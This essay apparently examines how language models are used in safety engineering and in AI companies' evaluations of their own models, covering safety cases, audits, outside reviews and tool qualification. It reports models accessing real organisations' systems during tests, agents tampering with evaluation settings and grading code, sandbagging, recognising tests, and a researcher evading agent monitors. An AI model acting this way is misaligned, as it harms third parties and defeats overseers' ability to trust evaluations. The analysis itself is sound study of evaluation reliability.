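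Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how the team collected old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, instead of looking for gaps in its safety. The ministry had "outsourced its thinking" along with the paperwork. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) called this culture "paper safety" and listed other faults, including excessive length, obscure language and too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. The review had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases".

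The Nimrod case supports Bloomfield's distinction, because the ministry obtained a document without the understanding that should have come with it. But it also weakens any simple preference for human authors, since people did this work by hand for years and still did not learn what they needed to know. Their aim seems to have mattered more than their method, because they set out to confirm what they already believed.

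We can only speculate about whether a language model would have helped. A program that searched for unfinished entries would have flagged 70 percent of the hazards immediately, and a defeater tool might have prompted questions about sources of fire. But a team that wanted to finish the paperwork could have used a model to fill in the open entries with fluent explanations of why each hazard was under control. That would have hidden gaps that any careful reader of the Nimrod case could see.

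### When a safety activity cannot reveal danger

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call an activity probatively blind if it gives people more confidence in safety than its findings justify. Under their definition, somebody carries out a specific activity, intending or believing that it will provide new information about safety, but the organisation's beliefs do not change as a result.

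Probative blindness differs from neglecting safety. An organisation with a probatively blind fault tree has spent time and money on it, and may be harder to warn afterwards than one that never drew a fault tree. The term applies to a particular piece of work, not to a whole method. The same team could do one HAZOP that uncovers a serious problem and another that only repeats what everyone believes.

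The Nimrod safety case, as the review describes it, fits the definition well. It was supposed to establish whether the aircraft was safe, and those involved believed the same thing before and after. But the third part of the definition is too broad if taken literally. A careful study of a safe brake may also leave everyone's beliefs unchanged, so calling it blind would be unfair. A better test is whether the study would have changed people's minds if the brake had been dangerous.

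That can be put in numbers. Suppose that 95 percent of brake designs are safe, and that engineers can write a convincing safety case for 98 percent of the safe designs but only 30 percent of the unsafe ones. For a design with a convincing case:

P(safe) = (0.95 × 0.98) / (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.30) ≈ 0.984

The human-written safety case lowers the estimated chance that the design is unsafe from 5 percent to about 1.6 percent. Suppose that a language model can write a convincing case for 98 percent of safe designs and the same share of unsafe ones. Its safety case then provides no information about whether the design is safe, and the estimate stays at 5 percent. An authority that trusted the generated case as much as the human-written one would underestimate the risk by a factor of about three. These figures are invented, but they show how a model can make safety cases less informative by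 making them easier to write.

The usual way of prompting makes this more likely. Odu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to create a safety case for the Baidu Apollo component, not to decide whether the component was safe enough to have one. Stroud lists sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and indifference to the truth among the typical faults of language models. A model with either fault would tend to complete the argument it was given, even if the evidence pointed the other way.

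Researchers could test this by giving a model two descriptions of the example brake that differ only in the wiring diagram and the track tests. One brake would be safe, and the other would have a shared power supply and a failed test. If the model writes an equally confident safety case for both, the cases are worthless as evidence, however closely they resemble an expert's. Researchers could also give the two descriptions to human authors, and give AI reviewers the two finished cases with all the evidence attached. None of the generation or review studies described here included a system that its researchers knew to be unsafe.

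## AI companies that use their models to evaluate their models

Before releasing a new model, an AI company usually tests whether it could help someone build a weapon, deceive its users or ignore their instructions. The company publishes the results in a system card, a report on the model's tests and risks. It does most of this work itself, as a car maker does when analysing faults in its own cars. Unlike a car, however, a language model can help with nearly every stage of its own assessment.

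Companies have a practical reason to use their models as evaluators, because people would take too long to read all the material. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) from the training of Claude Opus 4.8 alone. At one minute each, 300,000 transcripts would take a person 5,000 hours. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, experts spent "over a hundred hours" on the whole alignment assessment, which looks for unwanted behaviour.

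### Where an error can enter

Suppose a company wants to know how often its new model deletes a user's files without permission. AI can take part in six stages of the work.

| Stage | What the AI does | What an unnoticed error does to the published result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing scenarios | Invents situations in which the model might delete files | If every scenario forbids deletion outright, the result does not cover users who never mention it |
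| Running them | Plays the user and makes up the computer's responses | If the session looks artificial, the model may behave better than it would with a real user |
| Scoring | Decides whether each deletion was harmful | If the judge regards deletion as helpful tidying, the published rate is too low |
| Summarising | Condenses long transcripts for researchers | If the summary mentions only "cleaning up a folder", nobody opens the transcript |
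| Repairing test code | Fixes runs that crash | If the new code counts crashed runs as harmless, the published rate is too low |
| Drafting conclusions | Writes the text or compares it with the results | If "rarely, in our tests" becomes "rarely", the claim covers situations that nobody tested |

Fixing one line of evaluation code can change the result considerably. If 400 of 1,000 runs crash before the model does anything, and the model deletes files in 30 of the other 600, the rate is 5 percent. Counting the crashes as harmless lowers it to 3 percent. A programmer can find this mistake by reading the code, but a missing test scenario is harder to notice because rerunning and rescoring the existing ones will give the same reassuring result.

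Scoring errors may matter less when the company only wants to compare two models. A judge that is equally lenient towards both will still rank them correctly, although both rates will be too low. The comparison fails if the judge is more lenient towards the new model because of how that model describes its deletions.

In tests of dangerous abilities, faulty software tends to make a model look safer, because a model that cannot finish a task appears less capable. The effect can be large. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that, in one automated test of AI research skills, the model scored more than twice as high with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions.

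Errors also reach the published text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model announced in April, originally contained a quotation from Opus 4.6 that was attributed to the new model. The company removed it a day later and corrected its account of an outside organisation's findings. It did not say whether a person or a model had made these mistakes.

### Anthropic's statement of February 2026

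When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it reported that staff had used the model extensively, through the programming tool Claude Code, to debug the software that was evaluating it, analyse the results and fix problems, all under time pressure. The company described the evaluation process's increasing reliance on its own models as a structural challenge. It acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, could influence the infrastructure meant to measure its abilities.

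Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it believed that models trained by its current standard methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. But it warned that as models become more capable and schedules stay tight, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand" or rely on a model for tasks that affect the integrity of the evaluation. The company said it was monitoring the risk and developing countermeasures.

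The second reason is partly circular, because some of the missing evidence would have had to come from software that Opus 4.6 had helped repair, although Anthropic also had reports from its employees and results from outside testers. The first reason does not depend on that software, but it is a general belief about how training works.

Neither reason covers ordinary mistakes. A model with no bad intentions could easily write the line of code that counts crashed runs as harmless, and a hurried employee could accept it. The warning about code that staff do not fully understand applies equally to this case, which engineers would probably consider more likely.

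Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, published a few days after the system card, treats the model's inability to undermine its alignment assessment as a separate claim. One argument for it is that Opus 4.6 was not very reliable on complex tasks. This partly resolves the circularity of using a model to evaluate itself, because an incapable model could not interfere successfully even if it tried. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

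A bug in the automated tests would also have affected some decisions less than others. Opus 4.6's results had roughly reached the level at which tests alone could no longer rule out that it could do an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could fully automate such a job. These were human judgements, though they came from people who work for the company.

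### The audit of Claude Opus 4.8

Three months later, Anthropic described how it had used AI to run and score a large audit of Opus 4.8. The audit used about 1,300 short scenario descriptions, most of them written by people. An investigator model turned each description into a session with Opus 4.8. It wrote instructions, played the user, and either made up tool results or connected Opus 4.8 to an isolated computer. A judge model then scored Opus 4.8's behaviour on several dozen measures, such as deception and recklessness.

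Two investigator models, Mythos Preview and a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without the usual safeguards, worked through the whole list, producing about 2,600 sessions. According to the captions under the results, the investigator models also did the scoring, so the "separate judge" was probably a separate run of the same models.

Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 on most measures and showed no sign of coherent dangerous goals, but occasionally cooperated with extreme misuse. The two investigators generally agreed, and they never gave significant results in opposite directions on the same measure.

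A critic of the system card objected in June 2026 that agreement between such closely related models may reflect shared assumptions. The objection is sound. Suppose two judges each miss 20 percent of deceptive answers. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same answer only 4 percent of the time, and they will agree on 68 percent of the deceptive answers. If they have the same blind spot, they will miss the same 20 percent and agree every time, so the less useful pair of judges will have the higher rate of agreement.

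Anthropic tests whether Claude models favour work by other Claude models. This can reveal favouritism, but a blind spot shared by the judge and the model it grades would affect the scores regardless of who the judge identified as the author.

The agreement still makes it less likely that the results come from a quirk of one investigator. Most of the scenarios came from people, and staff read hundreds or thousands of transcripts from the wider assessment. Much of the comparison with Opus 4.7 would also hold if a blind spot affected every Claude model equally. The system card contains no evidence that the judges missed anything serious, but their agreement could not have revealed a problem they all missed.

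Another weakness is that some of the sessions were recognisably artificial. Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to estimate how likely each transcript was to be an artificial test. The model easily distinguished fully simulated sessions from 89 real ones between employees and Claude, but had more trouble with sessions that continued real work on an isolated computer. Anthropic found the model's success with the fully simulated sessions concerning, because it had put more effort into making its simulations realistic than it sees in most other alignment tests. Opus 4.8 could have behaved better because it recognised a test, but the finding does not show that it did.

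Opus 4.7 wrote summaries of the training transcripts and rated each one for surprising or concerning behaviour, and several researchers read summaries and related transcripts. In roughly one training episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 wrote about what might earn a good grade, which differed from what the task was meant to achieve. An analysis of Opus 4.8's internal activity suggested that similar reasoning occurred in some episodes without appearing in the text. Summaries of the text could not have included this unwritten reasoning.

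### A model as reviewer of the report

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview review a nearly finished draft of the alignment chapter. The model could read many of the company's internal Slack channels, including most of the discussion of the assessment, and had to judge whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. It found no false statements, but pointed out that no test specifically checked for attempts to game the training process. The company agreed that it would ideally measure this better.

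That comment was useful because it pointed out an omission, and reviewers of engineering analyses often struggle to find omissions. But the review could only compare the draft with what employees had discussed. If nobody at the company had noticed a problem, it would be missing from both.

The review was also open to anchoring. When staff first tried it, the model found its earlier review of the Opus 4.7 system card and wrote a very similar one. Staff then told it not to read previous reviews. If they had not noticed the similarity, they might have mistaken the second review for an independent judgement that agreed with the first.

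### A search that missed an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The model was working in an outside partner's test environment that had been connected to the internet by mistake.

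Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case. The company had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' risk assessments. One contained an incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

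In this case, an omission by AI led the company to publish a count of three incidents instead of four. Rereading the original findings would not have revealed the error, because they did not include the missing transcripts. Staff noticed the gap only because they had to assemble the material again for someone else.

The fourth incident happened before the February system card, in which Anthropic stated that it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in Opus 4.6. Nobody knew about the incident at the time, so Anthropic could not take it into account when writing the card. The incident doesn't refute the statement. Anthropic judged Claude's actions in all four cases misaligned but narrow, because the models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given.

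Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This search is more reassuring than the July one, mainly because it covered far more transcripts. But finding the four known incidents again is weak evidence of how well Claude reviews transcripts. A reviewer that detected only half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and all four came from tests built by the same partner.

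### Why the risk rating rose

Under its safety policy, Anthropic also publishes risk reports covering all its models and its safeguards. In April, it rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted to errors that it considered harmless at that level of capability, but which showed that it was not being rigorous enough for more capable models.

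Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" and changed the rating to reflect its uncertainty. Anthropic gives the same explanation in the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, where it attributes the uncertainty to incidents in cybersecurity tests.

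This reaction seems sensible. The incidents were not catastrophic, but they showed that the company could run tests for months without knowing that the tests were connected to the internet. A failure in the testing process is a reason to trust its other results less, even when none has turned out to be wrong.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have drawn a stronger conclusion. Anthropic argues in part that it would notice if its models were seriously misaligned, because it monitors how they behave. Mowshowitz replies that it didn't notice the internet access in more than 141,000 test runs until the events at OpenAI prompted it to look. He slightly overstates the number, because Anthropic describes these as runs in which Claude could have obtained access. Monitoring employees' everyday use of a model is also a different task from checking a partner's test environment.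 Still, Anthropic's confidence in both cases depended on nobody having reported a problem.

Many of the report's other claims depend on its claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that those other claims would fail if this one were false. An engineer would mark its failure as a common cause in a fault tree. The evidence for the claim comes mainly from tests, and the report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

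The August report again includes a review by Claude. The reviewer was Mythos 5, one of the models that the report assesses. It had access to Slack, internal documents and the company's code, and finished in 24 minutes. The review begins by disclosing a conflict of interest, since a Claude model is reviewing an assessment of Claude models. Readers need this disclosure, but it does not make the review independent. The review also contains criticism, including the concern, noted by Mowshowitz, that a company that knows what it will measure may improve the measurements without improving the model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the report but had not.

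### What outside evaluators checked

Outside reviews of Anthropic's assessments have varied greatly in depth. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the August report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A reviewer who sees only the report can find weak arguments in it but, like an engineer who has only the fault tree, is poorly placed to find incidents it leaves out.

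METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and could redact confidential information, but METR was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had done so. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research.

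METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), based on an unredacted version, found the evidence on Opus 4.6 generally clear but called for more analysis in some places. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, though it did not find that the risk was high.

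Other checks produced new evidence instead of assessing the company's own. METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving AI to test the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. However, monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR believes that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Trying to evade the monitors in this way teaches more about how well they work than reading a description of them would.

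The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In June, Anthropic had rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's.

The two results are compatible. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, and its task was to break into a simulated network, so the rate of 9 in 43 is weak evidence about ordinary use. But a good average over 1,300 varied scenarios can hide bad behavior in one kind of situation. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), earlier system cards had already described both underlying problems, motivated reasoning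 and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company's own assessment had therefore identified these tendencies but not predicted how serious they could become.

Outside groups evaluate other companies' models as well as Anthropic's. METR, for example, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Anthropic is open about using AI evaluators, which can make it seem more dependent on them than its competitors are, but a company that publishes less about its methods may depend on them just as much.

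### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind has published a safety case, similar to those in engineering, for the claim that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers, including Bloomfield, each spent about one day a week on the review for three months.

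The safety case has two main steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model needs both the stealth of a top human expert and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The conclusion follows if both steps are true, so Barrett and colleagues looked for severe harm that had required no great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software and lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended orders. In both cases, access to a sensitive system and a failure of routine checks were enough to cause the harm, without anyone having to hide anything.

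The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital incidents were both accidents, but a scheming model with the same access might need to get only one bad change through. CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers set as their threshold for severe financial harm. The reviewers set their own threshold because Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm".

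Google DeepMind also argues that people under its normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. It says threat modelling and examples support this argument, but the reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph about how well oversight of employees has worked in the past.

On the second step, they thought the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in actual use. They also objected that nothing ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

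Sandbagging would affect all the tests at once. Suppose five tests each have a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous ability. If they are independent, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. If there is also a 1 percent chance that the model is sandbagging on all of them, the chance that all five miss it rises to slightly more than 1 percent, and adding more tests of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

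The scope of the case was also unclear. It covers "internal deployment", which could mean use by a small research team or by most of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether it applied to the language model alone or also to its tools and memory. Google DeepMind mentions possible threats from using the model in AI research and safety work, but does not specify which teams use it or how they supervise it. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the model was used to evaluate itself or its successors.

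Some of the criticism is harsh for what may have been a research exercise. Barrett and colleagues judged the document by the standards of a real deployment decision, although they did not know whether Google DeepMind had used it for one. Several of their objections also concern departures from a notation and framework that Bloomfield helped develop. They praise the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument and regard the gaps as typical of the field.

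### How far the comparison with engineering holds

These evaluations can fail in many of the same ways as generated fault trees. The July search left out transcripts, just as a fault tree can leave out a power supply, and nothing in the results showed the gap. Using related models as investigators and judges reduces their independence, as sharing a design model does for designers and safety engineers. The time pressure that Anthropic described in February resembles the shortened schedules that worry Siddique.

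Engineers, however, usually have more than test results to rely on. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the many safety cases for AI models that argue a model is safe to release because its developers found nothing wrong with it at the end of development. The paper points out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and that testing only adds to the evidence. A mistake in one test therefore matters less for an engine than for a model whose safety case consists mostly of tests. Anthropic's risk report does include arguments about how the company trains its models, but nobody can yet work out a model's behaviour by inspecting its training, the way an engineer can work out the strength of a brake line.

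When a model evaluates itself or a closely related model, the same weakness can cause both a fault in the model and an error in the analysis. A model that does not recognise a misleading half-truth as deception is more likely to write one and also more likely to give it a good mark. The brake example does not have this part of the problem, because a leaking pipe has no influence on whether the FMEA software lists leaks.

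A brake also behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, while Opus 4.8 could often tell a simulated session from a real one. A brake cannot change its test either, but an AI model may be able to. In July 2026, according to an OpenAI statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), five of the company's agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Anthropic had described this kind of interference, in which a model influences the infrastructure that measures it, as a possibility in February.

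An AI company can also quickly repeat an automated audit with a different judge, whereas nobody can crash 2,600 cars to test one brake design in 1,300 situations. Whether the repeat audit reveals anything depends on how much the new judge differs from the old one.

Errors can also pass from one model to the next. Barrett and colleagues describe how a current model could weaken a company's safety infrastructure, either deliberately or because staff rely on it too much, and leave a gap that a later model exploits. The second route requires no scheming. If Opus 4.7 consistently overlooks one kind of deception, it will overlook it in Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 may then help to assess its successor with the same weakness. Anthropic keeps the prompts and tools of its alignment tests separate from those it uses in training, so a model cannot just learn to pass those tests, but this separation does not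 correct a blind spot that the models already share.

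## Ways to keep the check independent

A second check adds little if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. The chance that an error survives both is:

P(both miss it) = P(first misses it) × P(second misses it, given that the first did)

If two independent checks each miss 20 percent of errors, only 4 percent get past both. If the second check instead misses 80 percent of the errors the first missed, 16 percent get past both, and the second check has added little. The share that gets through depends on what the checks have in common.

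| What two checks share | Example | What both will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Both start from the brake model without the power supply | Anything absent from the model |
| Method | Both consider one failure at a time | Combinations of failures, and accidents in which nothing fails |
| Training data | Two language models learned from the same published brake analyses | Hazards of unusual designs |
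| People | The reviewer helped to design the brake | Assumptions that the designers take for granted |
| Time pressure | Both must finish before the same approval date | Anything that takes a long time to find |

Using the same system description for the analysis and the check matters most for unseen errors, because no check that assumes the description is correct can catch them. A remedy that doesn't question the description may still be worth the effort.

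### Qualifying the tool

Industry's established safeguard against faulty engineering software is tool qualification. For cars, Part 8 of ISO 26262 sets out the procedure:

1. Engineers describe how the project will use the tool. The same program can get a different classification in another project, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA support for ISO 26262 tool qualification* points out.
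2. They rate the tool's impact. TI1 means that a fault in the tool cannot lead to the violation of a safety requirement, and TI2 means that it could.
3. They rate the chance of catching a wrong output. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* gives the definitions: TD1 for a high degree of confidence that the project will prevent or detect the error, TD2 for a medium degree, and TD3 for all other cases.
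4. They look up the tool confidence level. A TI1 tool is always TCL1. A TI2 tool is TCL1, TCL2 or TCL3, matching its TD rating.
5. A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3, the engineers gather evidence from past use, from an evaluation of how the supplier developed the tool, from tests of the tool, or from its development under a safety standard. The recommended methods depend on the confidence level and on the risk grade of the car's function.

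An FMEA generator for the brake is TI2, because a missing row can lead to a missing safety requirement. But the manufacturer can claim TD1 on the grounds that an engineer reviews every row, and then skip qualification. This is legitimate if the review catches the errors. However, the generator may make the reviewer less alert, which would weaken the review that justified the exemption.

The definitions do not give a minimum detection rate, so a company that has never measured how many errors its reviewers catch can still claim high confidence in them. It has an incentive to do so, but it is not required to. Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 compliance should all EDA tools be TCL1* calls it a common misconception that every tool should be in the lowest class. A company may use a TCL3 tool if it qualifies the tool. For a hazard generator, TD3 will often be the more honest rating.

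Aviation uses DO-330, a guide to tool qualification that accompanies DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. According to Rapita Systems, which makes testing tools, a company must qualify a tool if it uses the tool's unverified output to meet a DO-178C objective. The required qualification level depends on what a fault in the tool could do and on how critical the software is, rated from A (most critical) to D. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* gives the full matrix of levels, of which TQL-1 is the most demanding.

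| What a fault in the tool could do | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the company uses the result to justify reducing other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, without such a reduction | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The middle row of the matrix is useful for hazard analysis because a company that drops its HAZOP once software has listed the hazards depends on the software more than a company that uses the software and still does the HAZOP. However, the matrix applies to hazard generators only by analogy, because its criteria are for airborne software. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 tool qualification document* explains that each field has to define its own criteria before it can use DO-330.

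*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches code for errors, describes what qualifying the program would involve. Its developers would need a document specifying what the program should do and where its coverage ends, a verification plan, a process for handling anomalies, and control over which version engineers use. They might have to qualify the program again for each release that changes its capabilities.

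This procedure works reasonably well for a rule-based fault tree generator but badly for a language model, because suppliers replace their models every few months and nobody can write down the correct output for "list the hazards of this brake".

Qualifying a tool is expensive, but it provides good evidence that the tool derives its results correctly from its model. It does not protect against errors in the model itself. If a power supply is missing from the model, a generator that leaves it out of the analysis is working as specified. Dassault's tool had been qualified, and the Falcon 7X analysis still did not include a failure of the stabiliser's control unit.

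### Qualifying the workflow

Siddique therefore calls for qualifying the workflow instead of only the tool. A company would have to produce evidence about the generator, the reviewers, the order in which they work and the time they have. For example, it might show that its own engineers, reviewing this generator's output on a normal schedule, find a stated share of planted errors. Such evidence would cover how the draft affects the reviewer, which the ISO 26262 rating leaves to the company's judgement. But it could become outdated when the company changes the model, the staff or the schedule.

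Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, sort uses of language models in safety engineering by how autonomously the model works, how much its output matters and how easily people can inspect it. They also consider the psychology of trust, including the opposite risk, that engineers reject a useful tool without good reason. A workflow that makes reviewers suspicious of everything would waste much of what the software finds.

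*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) describes a more detailed scheme, in which engineers divide a workflow into small units. For each unit, they record whether AI takes part, what its output must satisfy, who or what decides whether to accept it, and what happens if the evidence is insufficient. Some units use fixed automatic checks, some rely on an authorised person, and some exclude AI.

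Tan tried this on a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 units. An AI wrote the program that defined the part's shape, and the result passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. Established software then calculated the stresses. The figures looked favourable, but Tan did not have enough evidence that a finer calculation would give the same answer. Under rules fixed before the run, Tan could not count the affected criteria as passed and referred them to engineering judgement.

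This is a good example of a rule preventing people from accepting a convenient number, but it is a single demonstration that Tan ran personally. Tan does not claim that it proves the workflow dependable or the wing safe. The scheme records who accepted an output, but Tan acknowledges that a person's acceptance does not show that the output is correct.

International standards are beginning to cover this use of AI. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), includes using AI to design and develop safety functions. Its planned successor, TS 22440, has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the scope of the first part also includes using AI to verify safety functions.

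The third part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page. The published scope of the first part covers risk factors, processes and methods, but does not mention how generated work affects the people who review it, so manufacturers should not assume that the finished specification will settle that question.

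### Working without the draft

In human-first work, the engineers can catch the missing power supply if they work from the wiring diagram or the car, but probably not if they start from the same model as the generator. The method requires a full manual analysis every time. The evidence for it comes from experiments in other fields, where people who decided before seeing advice relied less on wrong advice but still sometimes followed it. A company that adopts this method should save a dated copy of the engineers' list before they open the generated one, so that others can check that they worked in that order.

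People and software can also work in parallel and merge their findings later. This takes about as much labour, and during the merge someone may dismiss a hazard because it appears on only one list. A sensible rule would be to keep every such entry until somebody writes down the evidence against it.

Working separately also helps more if the software and the engineers start from different material. The software could use the design model, while the engineers use repair records, the wiring diagram and a finished car.

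A company that cannot afford this for every system could analyse one in ten by hand. It should choose that system at random and use a team that has not seen the generated analysis. Suppose the chosen system is a brake, and the team finds 25 genuine hazards, of which the software found only 20. The software has missed a fifth of the hazards the team found, so the company has reason to worry about the other nine systems, although one brake gives only a rough estimate of how often the software misses hazards.

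Periodic manual work also keeps engineers in practice, which would address Stein's concern about reviewers who gradually lose their skills. However, the argument for it is based on reasoning rather than trials with safety engineers.

### Checking the input and the sources

With some tools, engineers check the system description before the tool generates a safety analysis from it. The Fraunhofer IKS assistant turns an engineer's short text into a list of what the system should do, and proposes hazards only after the engineer has corrected the list. This check takes little effort and directly targets wrong premises. But the list is also generated, and the engineer may overlook a missing item in it as easily as in a hazard table.

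Another approach is to link every entry to its evidence. In *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, Hildebrandt (2026) proposes this for estimating how likely nuclear plant operators are to make a mistake. The language model must support each claim about a particular plant with an approved source or mark the claim as unsupported. In Hildebrandt's example, operators must recognise a ruptured steam generator tube, and the model may not rate how well they could carry out the response until it has the plant's procedure.

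For the brake, the statement "channel B has its own power supply" would need a link to a drawing. A reviewer who opens the drawing can refute the statement in a minute if it is false. Software can also find every entry without a link. But Hildebrandt points out that software cannot decide whether the evidence is sufficient, and that a completed form can create false confidence. Hildebrandt presents the design with an example but has not measured whether it reduces errors.

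Engineers can't find a missing row by following the analysis's links, because a missing row has none. They can partly solve this by also checking from the parts to the analysis. Each item on the factory's parts list would need at least one row or a written reason for having none. The missing power supply would then be obvious, provided that the list comes from purchasing records or a finished car and not from the incomplete design model. This check would not reveal a missing failure mode of a part that already has a row.

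### Planting errors

Planting errors in an analysis lets a company measure how well its reviewers work, which none of the other methods does. Someone outside the review team alters the analysis, records the changes and counts how many the reviewers find.

Suppose this person lowers ten severity ratings and deletes ten rows, and the reviewers find nine of the wrong ratings but only three of the deleted rows. The overall detection rate of 60 percent hides the fact that they missed most of the deleted rows, so a company should report the two rates separately.

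Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. With three of ten missing rows found, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Tan cites a standard statistical rule that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. A team that finds all 30 planted errors might therefore still miss one in ten. To show that it misses fewer than one in a hundred, it would have to find all of about 300 planted errors.

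Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Test designers can only delete hazards that someone has already thought of, so the missing rows will usually be familiar ones, which reviewers will probably find more easily than real omissions.

A better test of unseen errors is to alter the system description before the software uses it. The tester could remove the power supply from a correct brake model, generate the fault tree and give it to reviewers who also have the wiring diagram. Every branch of the tree would match the altered model, so only a reviewer who consulted the diagram would find the error.

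The main drawbacks are the time it takes reviewers and the risk of leaving a planted error in a real analysis. Using copies of old projects avoids that risk, but reviewers who recognise the project may remember the answer. The company would be able to base its TD rating under ISO 26262 on measurements.

The same approach works for software. Hildebrandt suggests test cases that omit a document the language model needs, such as the operators' procedure. The model should report that the document is missing, and it fails the test if it writes a plausible assessment anyway.

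### A second AI as checker

A second language model is much cheaper than a second engineer, but often less independent than it appears. A judge from the same family as the model it checks may miss the same errors, and switching to another supplier only partly solves this. Tan cites work by Kim and colleagues, who found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

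In Liu and Gao's code-checking tests, false assurances that a safeguard was present did more harm than false alarms that one was missing. Answers from one model, deepseek-chat, disputed false alarms 80 percent of the time but false assurances only 28 percent of the time.

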